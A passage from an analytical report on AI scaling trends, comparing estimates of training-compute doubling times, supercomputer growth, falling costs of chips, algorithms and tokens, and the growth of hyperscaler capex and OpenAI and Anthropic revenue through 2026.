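Lohn and Musser expected the 3.4-month doubling to end within two to three years at the latest, if it had not ended already, and by their own figures it had. They wrote that it had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3, but GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trendline. They also estimated that GPT-3 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which over seven and a half years implies a doubling time of slightly more than four and a half months.

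Their broader conclusion, that future progress would have to rely less on compute, has held up less well. Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 600,000 petaflop/s-days. The trendline had projected a run about twice that size two years earlier, but Gemini Ultra still used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-3.

### Counting more models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about eight times as many as in OpenAI's original chart. They included systems that had advanced the state of the art and were notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. They used their own judgment for recent systems, which had not had time to gather citations.

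"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" divides the history of training compute into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010, as deep learning took over, it doubled every 5.7 months. In late 2015, companies began to train a few models that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of their time, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Compute for these large-scale models doubled every 9.9 months, while compute for other models kept doubling at the earlier rate.

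The evidence for the third era is thin. The era contains only 16 models, and the 95 percent interval for its doubling time runs from 7.7 to 17.1 months. The team first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to select them. They wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction" between large-scale models and the rest.

In May 2024 Epoch AI, by then working with three times as many estimates, dropped the distinction and defined frontier models as those whose training runs were among the ten largest when they were released. Compute for these models had grown 5.3x a year since 2010, and compute for all notable models 4.1x a year. Epoch also found that frontier growth slowed to about 4.2x a year around 2018. It suggested, though not confidently, that this was because early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available,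 so researchers could scale up quickly until a run needed a large dedicated cluster. Epoch recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of recent growth and as a starting point for forecasts.

Epoch checked that range by projecting from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to GPT-4 (March 2023). Growth of 4x a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and 5x gives 3 × 10^25, on either side of GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given about 3 × 10^26, fifteen times the estimate. But Epoch chose its range after seeing GPT-4. Data available in 2020 showed growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, so a forecaster using those rates would have projected between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

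Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its 90 percent interval is 4x to 6x a year, or a doubling time of 4.6 to 6 months.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | 3.4 months |
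| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.3x | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 5.8 months |
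| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Five largest language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 5.2 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that DeepMind trained in 2017 with far more compute than any earlier system. AlphaGo Zero was near the end of OpenAI's 2018 chart, where it made the fitted line steeper and the estimated doubling time shorter. In 2022 studies that covered later years, both programs were near the start of the data, where they made the line flatter and the doubling time longer.

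Epoch leaves the two programs out of its preferred estimate because they used most of their compute to simulate games for training data, which makes them poor examples of modern AI. That is reasonable when forecasting language models, but OpenAI's claim was about the largest training runs of any kind, so a test of it has to include them.

The choice of years matters about as much. When Sevilla's team limited their own data to OpenAI's period, from September 2012 to December 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's. Extending the period to early 2022 raised it to 5.7 months. OpenAI measured its period correctly, but compute grew unusually fast in those years.

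The estimated doubling time also depends on which models are counted. Record-setting runs are few, so each one has a large effect on the result. For the records from 2016 to 2022, the table in Sevilla and colleagues' paper gives a doubling time of 8.5 months, with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3, while their text rounds the result to a year. Counting all notable models gives a steadier figure, but it can mix growth at the frontier with catch-up by models that started behind. Language models started far behind the largest game-playing systems, and their compute grew 9.5x a year as they closed the gap. Once the largest language models had caught up, around mid-2020, growth fell to about 5x a year. Epoch AI found similar growth among frontier models whether it counted the top five, ten or fifteen.

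### The computers behind the training runs

Training runs can't keep growing faster than the machines they run on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on some 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and measured growth among those that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Their computing speed grew 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Hardware costs rose 1.9x a year and power needs 2.0x.

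The doubling time here also depends on whether one tracks the record holder or a larger group. The leading system in early 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 chips and which was more than 50 times as fast. The leading system's speed therefore doubled about every 13 months, compared with every nine months for the top ten. It grew more slowly because Summit was unusually large for its time. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may miss some of the leading systems.

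Training compute has grown faster than supercomputers partly because developers train for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020 and attributes about a third of that growth to longer runs. It considers runs much longer than a year unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about 2.8x a year and the doubling time would rise from 5.3 to nearly 8 months. Developers could make up the difference by spreading a run over several sites or by building data center capacity faster, which they have been doing. Since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months.

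### Extending the 3.4-month trend to 2025

Extending OpenAI's trend from AlphaGo Zero shows how far off a doubling time can be after a few years. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, while Lyzhov's ratio of 1.5 between GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero implies about 2.1 × 10^23. A starting point of 2 × 10^23 is close enough, since an error of a factor of two would shift the trend by only one doubling.

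DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The largest known training run in Epoch's data is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, 93 months later. At 3.4 months per doubling, that is 27.4 doublings:

2 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10^31 FLOP.

Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The extrapolation is nearly 70,000 times that estimate. At the price Lohn and Musser used, the predicted run would have cost about $180 trillion, several times the annual output of the United States.

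Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because that record lay well above the fitted line. Lohn and Musser read the line as 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020. Extending it from there gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in July 2025, which is still about 1,000 times too high.

| Starting point | Growth assumed | Predicted for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 3.4 × 10^31 FLOP | 70,000 times as much |
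| OpenAI's trendline, May 2020 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 5 × 10^29 FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5x a year | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 2.5 times as much |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 4x a year | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.8 times as much |

Training compute increased about 2,500-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every 8.2 months. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, it doubled every 5.8 months. The two figures differ because the record for training compute barely rose between 2017 and 2020.

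Carey also calculated when the trend would reach the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. Using a median estimate of 10^18 FLOP per second, he got about 7 million petaflop/s-days and expected the trend to pass that amount within three and a half years, by early 2022. Grok 4 came close about seven years after he wrote, with nearly 6 million petaflop/s-days of training compute.

### What developers do not disclose

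Amodei and Hernandez could take most of their numbers from published papers and confirm them with the authors. Today, outsiders generally don't know how many chips were used to train a leading 2026 model, how long the run lasted, how fully the chips were used, or how much of the compute went into each stage of training.

Epoch AI marks many of its estimates for recent models as imprecise or speculative. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on company comments that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At 5x a year, training compute would take about 16 months to grow from the low end of that range to the high end. For some other models, Epoch inferred the compute from benchmark scores. Those estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts performance, because Epoch assumed that it does when making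 them.

Data center capacity gives a rough idea of how large a training run could be. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs one site could complete in a month. By November 2026, Epoch's dashboard listed a larger site, Colossus 2, with capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second and the site runs at 40 percent of full speed for 90 days, it can perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times Grok 4's estimated total. Growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would require a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by the same month.

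A training run on the 5x trend was feasible in late 2026, but developers may not have carried one out, since they also need their chips for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how five large developers divide their capacity among research, training and inference, but a company's total for training does not show the size of any single run. Newer models also don't always use more training compute. GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 may still be the largest run, in which case the record has stood for 16 months. If a larger run has taken place, its developer has not published enough for Epoch to count it.

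## Falling costs of chips, algorithms and AI use, 2020 to 2026

Training compute has grown about 5x a year, mainly because companies have paid for more of it. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5x a year, so cheaper computing accounts for only about 1.4x a year. Moore's 1965 forecast concerned the cost of each component, so its closest parallel in AI is a falling cost.

When people say that AI is getting cheaper, they may mean that a dollar buys more computing power, that training a model to a given standard takes less computation, or that customers pay less for a given result. These three measures have changed at very different rates.

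### Computing power per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, which is close to Moore's law and to the much longer history of computing. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on another Epoch study, gives a growth rate of 51 percent a year for computing in general between 1940 and 2001.

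Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most new spending. Because the data contain only one jump, the estimated rate of improvement depends heavily on where the period begins and ends, and a period ending in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

Newer chips also cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as the P100 of 2016, but it performs about 200 times as well, so each dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Over the roughly nine years between the two chips, performance doubled about every 14 months and performance per dollar about every 21 months.

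"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is the claim that the AI performance of the company's chips more than doubles every two years. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has described a still faster gain, with the speed at which a single chip runs AI models rising 1,000-fold in ten years, or doubling every year. Like House's 18-month version of Moore's law, Huang's law covers chip speed but not cost.

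Part of the gain in speed came from using shorter numbers, which a chip can multiply faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites work by Hobbhahn and colleagues, who found that the price-performance of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years. According to the paper, specialized features such as support for shorter numbers provided up to a further tenfold gain. Chip designers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because going from 32 bits to 4 takes only three halvings and leaves little to remove. Moore foresaw the same kind of limit in 1975.

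Arithmetic speed is also only part of what makes a chip good at running AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that measure, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6x in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6x. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so their ratio, about 1.8x, is the extra gain from chips better suited to running agents.

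### Compute needed for a fixed result

Better algorithms lower the cost of AI even if chips stay the same. To measure how fast this happens, researchers choose a level of performance and find out how little compute a model needs to reach it at different dates. If the requirement falls from C₀ to C₁ in t months, the halving time is

t / log₂(C₀ / C₁).

Hernandez and Brown (2020) applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown's result led Cotra to expect fairly slow algorithmic progress.

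*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is about a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Because retraining large language models to compare them is expensive, Ho and colleagues used published results for more than 200 models. They fitted equations that predict a model's error from its size, training data and date, and then calculated how much compute the later methods saved.

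Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a similar rate, with better training techniques and data making models 3x cheaper to develop each year. Its example is DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that became the best open model of its time using a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. Both models came out in 2024, so an estimate based on that pair alone would be far higher than 3x a year.

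Other estimates from 2025 vary much more widely. Epoch AI put progress at about 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put it at 16x to 60x. A rate of 1x a year would mean no progress, and 60x would mean a halving time of two months.

These estimates are difficult to make because they require the training compute of recent models, which developers rarely disclose. It is also unclear how to count small models trained on a larger model's answers. Such a model can reach an earlier level of performance very cheaply, but only after someone has paid to train the larger one.

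### Capability per parameter

Customers benefit from better algorithms partly through smaller models. A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them generally needs less computation for each request. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a measure of how much capability developers get from each parameter:

capability density = effective number of parameters / actual number of parameters.

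A model's effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. To estimate it, the researchers trained six small models, with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fitted a curve relating size and training data to error. They used larger open models to fit a second curve relating error to benchmark scores. Working backward through both curves gives the effective size for any score. A model's density is its effective size divided by its actual size, so a 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

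Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The highest density achieved by any model followed

ln(maximum density) = A × t + B,

with A at about 0.007 per day, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched a model that had come out four months earlier with about three times as many parameters. If chips also keep improving under Moore's law, the effective size of the models that a given chip can run grows faster than either trend alone.

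But a denser model isn't necessarily cheaper to train. The reference curve assumes training on one trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. A small model trained on more text than that gets a higher effective size, so some of the gain in density comes from longer training. Longer training makes the model more expensive to create, though cheaper to run.

The trend also depends on what the benchmarks test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested whether it holds for factual knowledge, using 100 models from September 2023 to June 2026, all open-weight (anyone can download and run them). If density had doubled every 3.5 months on this measure, models of a given size would have gained about 15 percentage points of accuracy a year. The actual gain was about a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Small models have become much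 better at reasoning, but they store about as many facts per parameter as before, so a customer who needs obscure facts can't simply switch to a newer model half the size.

### The price of a token

Companies charge developers for AI models by the token and quote prices per million tokens. In *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. He compared this with Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every 18 months. That is equivalent to about 1.6x a year. Appenzeller (2024), writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had published the tenfold figure three months earlier under the name "LLMflation" and also compared it with Moore's law.

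Altman sells AI and Andreessen Horowitz invests in it, but figures from other sources are as high as theirs or higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of about 19x a year.

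How fast the price of using AI falls depends heavily on the level of performance. Epoch AI examined six benchmarks and found that the token price of reaching a given score fell by between 9x and 900x a year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40x a year. The fastest declines all came from the most recent year of data, and Epoch was less confident that they would last. A price falling 900x a year halves every five weeks, so that rate probably reflects one steep drop.

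### The price of a task

A customer who wants a piece of work done pays for all the tokens it takes:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 2 cents. A year later, a new model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 10,000 tokens on the same task, which now costs 1 cent. The token price has fallen tenfold, but the task uses five times as many tokens, so its cost has only halved. The halving time is about 3.6 months for the token price and 12 months for the cost of the task. If the new model had used 20,000 tokens, the task would still have cost 2 cents.

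Newer models use more tokens mainly because many are reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer, and customers pay for these steps too. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes how such models become more accurate on many tasks as people spend more on running them.

Token prices can also rise. GPT-5.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to SemiAnalysis. GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same prices in July 2026, while Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 series, cost $1 and $6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient inference, achieved partly by using Sol to optimize the software.

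Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for rising token use by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time.

Here β₂ is the rate at which cost changes when performance stays the same. The analysis focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Among these, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in science, mathematics and software engineering, although the software estimate rests on only 21 data points. With all models included, the declines were smaller by almost a factor of two.

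To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. After subtracting the effect of cheaper chips, they attributed about 3x a year of the price decline to better algorithms. Combined with Epoch's 1.49x a year for chips, that accounts for about 4.5x a year and leaves a factor of roughly 1.1 to 2.2 for competition and everything else. Despite these gains, the cost of running the best models rose 3x to 18x a year over the same period.

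Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a somewhat higher estimate in September 2026. They identified the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games, taking into account how many tokens it used. They found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13x a year since 2023. In one of their examples, reported by Pplware, OpenAI's o3 could answer graduate-level science questions with about 81 percent accuracy for $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004.

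Costs fell fastest for new capabilities. When a model first reached a given score, the cost of matching it was falling by 66 percent a quarter, or about 75x a year. Two years later the decline was 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7x a year, less than half Altman's rate. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without having tested it, that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, the cost of producing AI may not be falling as fast as its price, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out.

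Epoch presented its result as evidence that AI is getting cheaper faster than earlier transformative technologies, including computing. But Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that Epoch's series for computing stops in 2001, and that its AI prices before 2023 are extrapolations. The comparison is between three years of AI prices and six decades of computing prices, so it gives little evidence of whether AI prices can keep falling this fast for as long.

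### The cheapest model and the whole market

These estimates describe a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, which few real customers do. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how prices changed across the whole market. It combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on benchmark scores, then used a regression to compare token prices in different months at the same capability.

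From January 2025 to July 2026, this quality-adjusted price fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 1.7 each year and halves every 16 months, close to the 18-month version of Moore's law that Altman thought AI had far outpaced.

| Source | Period | Price of | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, quoted by PYMNTS | 2022–2024 | Tokens at GPT-3.5's level | 19x | 2.8 months |
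| Epoch AI, token prices | 2023–2025 | Tokens at a fixed score | 9x to 900x | 1.2 to 3.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5x to 10x | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, task costs | 2023–2026 | An answer at a fixed score | 13x | 3.2 months |
| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Tokens across the market, adjusted for capability | 1.7x | 16 months |

Zhu's result covers the whole market, but that explains only part of the gap between it and the others. Zhu also tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, and that price fell only 1.6x to 2.3x a year, depending on the level. The results also cover different periods and performance levels. Zhu's 40 percent figure starts in January 2025, after some of the steepest declines, and the quality-adjusted price did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

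Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar prices, rather than from companies cutting the prices of existing models. An index that follows each model's own price fell 7 percent a year. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Economists had seen the same pattern with microprocessors, where chipmakers left the list prices of older chips unchanged and an official index therefore understated the fall in prices.

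The 40 percent figure also depends on how Zhu measures capability. Zhu flagged six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them barely changes the ranking of models, but it changes the gaps between their capability scores, which the price index depends on. The annual decline ranges from 29 to 59 percent across the different ways of handling these benchmarks and the errors in the capability scores.

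The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price per completed task, but the November revision withdraws it. The testing company Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The index therefore can't detect changes in a model's token use over time. Depending on the method and starting month, estimates of the annual price change range from more than a doubling to a 38 percent fall, and none is statistically distinguishable from no change. These estimates don't contradict Epoch's 13x figure, because Zhu's task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

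## Growth in AI investment and revenue, 2023 to 2026

Chips, algorithms and AI answers have all become cheaper, but companies spend far more on AI each year than the year before. This growth in spending is the main difference from Moore's law, under which customers got more components for about the same money.

Claims about AI spending mix up the cost of training a single model, capital expenditure (capex), and revenue. Capex is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and it covers much more than training. Revenue is what customers pay, and it determines how long the spending can keep growing without outside money.

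### How much of the growth in compute is money

Cottier and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, doubling every 9.5 months. They included the cost of energy and of the share of the hardware's useful life that each run used up. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 3.5x a year, or a doubling every 6.6 months.

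Multiplying this by the 1.49x yearly growth in price-performance gives the growth in training compute:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2.

This is close to the 5x a year that Epoch measures directly. Spending contributes about 1.8 doublings a year and better chips about 0.6, so roughly three quarters of the growth comes from spending. The split is approximate because the compute trend begins in 2020 and the price-performance trend in 2023.

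If a developer spends $100 million on a training run and follows these rates for five years, the final run uses about 3,900 times as much compute and costs $52.5 billion. If the budget stayed at $100 million, better chips alone would provide 7.3 times as much compute. Moore's law gives a 5.7-fold increase over the same five years, so without the extra money, AI training compute would grow at a pace close to that of computing in general.

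### Capital expenditure

The most widely quoted series is the combined capital expenditure (capex) of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. After first-quarter earnings, the Financial Times counted $725 billion of planned spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the $410 billion spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Third-quarter earnings barely changed the total. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the companies' guidance at $720 billion to $740 billion and their third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

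| Year | Capex of the four companies | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 1.6x |
| 2026, guidance in October | $720 billion to $740 billion | About 1.8x |
| 2027, Fitzgerald's expectation | About $1 trillion | About 1.4x |

The 2024 figure follows from Fitzgerald's remark that the latest quarter equaled 84 percent of that whole year's spending. At 77 percent a year, capex doubles in

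12 × ln 2 / ln 1.77 ≈ 14.6 months.

Forecasters underestimated this growth. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) described a common forecast that the combined capital spending of these companies and the software company Oracle would grow 36 percent, a rate that doubles spending every 27 months. By January 2026, the four companies' own guidance, without Oracle, already exceeded $640 billion.

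The total depends on what one counts. Fitzgerald's figure for the first nine months of 2026 is over $515 billion, including finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. A Turkish tally of spending on property and equipment, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), gives $496.7 billion for the same companies and months. Some data centers hardly appear in either figure. Meta, for instance, is paying 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will lease the finished buildings.

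IEEE ComSoc estimated that AI accounts for about 75 percent of planned 2026 spending. Some of the increase in spending also buys no extra computing power. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to higher memory prices. Without that $25 billion, the four companies' planned growth would have been 71 percent.

The choice of companies could soon matter more than any of these adjustments. A series limited to the usual four companies would exclude SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language article based on Financial Times figures.

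Chip sales offer a rough check on the capex trend. If spending grows 1.77x a year and each dollar buys 1.49x as much computing power, purchases of computing power should grow about 2.6x a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6x in 2023. Higher spending, then, accounts for about three fifths of the growth in computing power across the industry, compared with three quarters for the largest training runs.

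The gap between those growth rates also limits how long the largest training runs can keep growing this fast. If the largest run grows 5x a year and the world's AI computing capacity grows 2.5x, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. If that share were 2 percent today, it would reach 100 percent in less than six years.

### When the spending would reach a ceiling

Extending the capex trend shows how soon it has to bend. Assume that US GDP is $32 trillion in 2026 and grows 5 percent a year in current dollars, while capex starts at $730 billion and grows 77 percent a year. The time until capex reaches 10 percent of GDP is

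ln(3.2 / 0.73) / ln(1.77 / 1.05) ≈ 2.8 years.

Capex would therefore pass 10 percent of US GDP in 2029 and exceed total GDP in 2034. At 37 percent a year, the slower growth rate implied by Fitzgerald's figure of $1 trillion for 2027, it would pass 10 percent in 2032, only three years later.

Ten percent is an arbitrary threshold, and the companies spend part of the money outside the United States. But the four companies' capex, at about 2.3 percent of GDP, is already more than twice the limit that Carey set for a single government-funded experiment, based on the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

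The companies' own cash is a nearer limit. By the Turkish tally, their capex rose 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, while their operating cash flow rose only 24 percent, to $498 billion. Capex therefore rose from 64 percent of operating cash flow a year earlier to nearly all of it. If both growth rates continued for another year, capex would be more than one and a half times operating cash flow, and the companies would need to fund over a third of it from other sources.

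Alphabet and Meta have already stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. This freed up cash, but they have no buybacks left to cut.

Moore's law also depended on growing investment. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The number of components on a chip doubles twice in that time, so the factory cost per component falls by half if the factory makes as many chips as before. At its current growth rate, AI capex would rise nearly tenfold in four years.

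Even at the pace of Rock's law, the newest factories became too expensive for most chipmakers. The industry could keep building them because its sales grew along with factory costs. Whether AI investment can keep growing also depends on revenue.

### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's revenue times 12. A fast-growing company's run rate is far above the revenue it booked over the past year.

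| Company | Date | Run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | $20 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Unnamed source on what OpenAI told investors |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press report that names no source |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | Analyst report |
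| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47 billion | Press report |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Over $65 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | $81 billion | Company filing |

OpenAI's September figure shows how unreliable such numbers can be. News organizations first reported a run rate of nearly $70 billion, which *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) then corrected to $50 billion. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (Irish Times, 2026) cites an unnamed source who attributed most of the difference to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies such as Amazon make on its behalf, but OpenAI excludes such sales.

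Correcting the September run rate from $70 billion to $50 billion lengthens the doubling time from 5.0 to 6.8 months, measured from $20 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth over the next two months, which raises the doubling time since the end of 2025 to 8.3 months.

Comparing the two companies directly is also difficult. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, and it pays them about 16 percent of that revenue. Subtracting those payments would reduce its total revenue by about 8 percent, while excluding all sales through partners would reduce it by about half.

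Anthropic's revenue figures became more reliable when it published its accounts for its IPO. It had revenue of $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports $4.59 billion for 2025, up 1,089 percent from the previous year, which implies about $386 million for 2024. That almost twelvefold increase means revenue doubled every 3.4 months on average, coincidentally the same doubling time OpenAI reported for training compute in 2018.

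Revenue could not keep doubling that fast for much longer than training compute did. Twelvefold annual growth would take Anthropic's revenue from $4.59 billion in 2025 to nearly $8 trillion in 2028. Growth has already slowed. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, a doubling time of 2.3 months, and then to about $17 billion in the third, a doubling time of 5.4 months.

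Growth in Anthropic's run rate slowed in the same way. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) gives run rates of $9 billion in December and $47 billion in May, which means the run rate doubled every 2.1 months. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* gives $81 billion for October, which means it doubled every 6.4 months from May. Annual totals will take longer to show the slowdown. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2026 may still be about twelve times that of 2025, because most of the fast growth happened early in the year.

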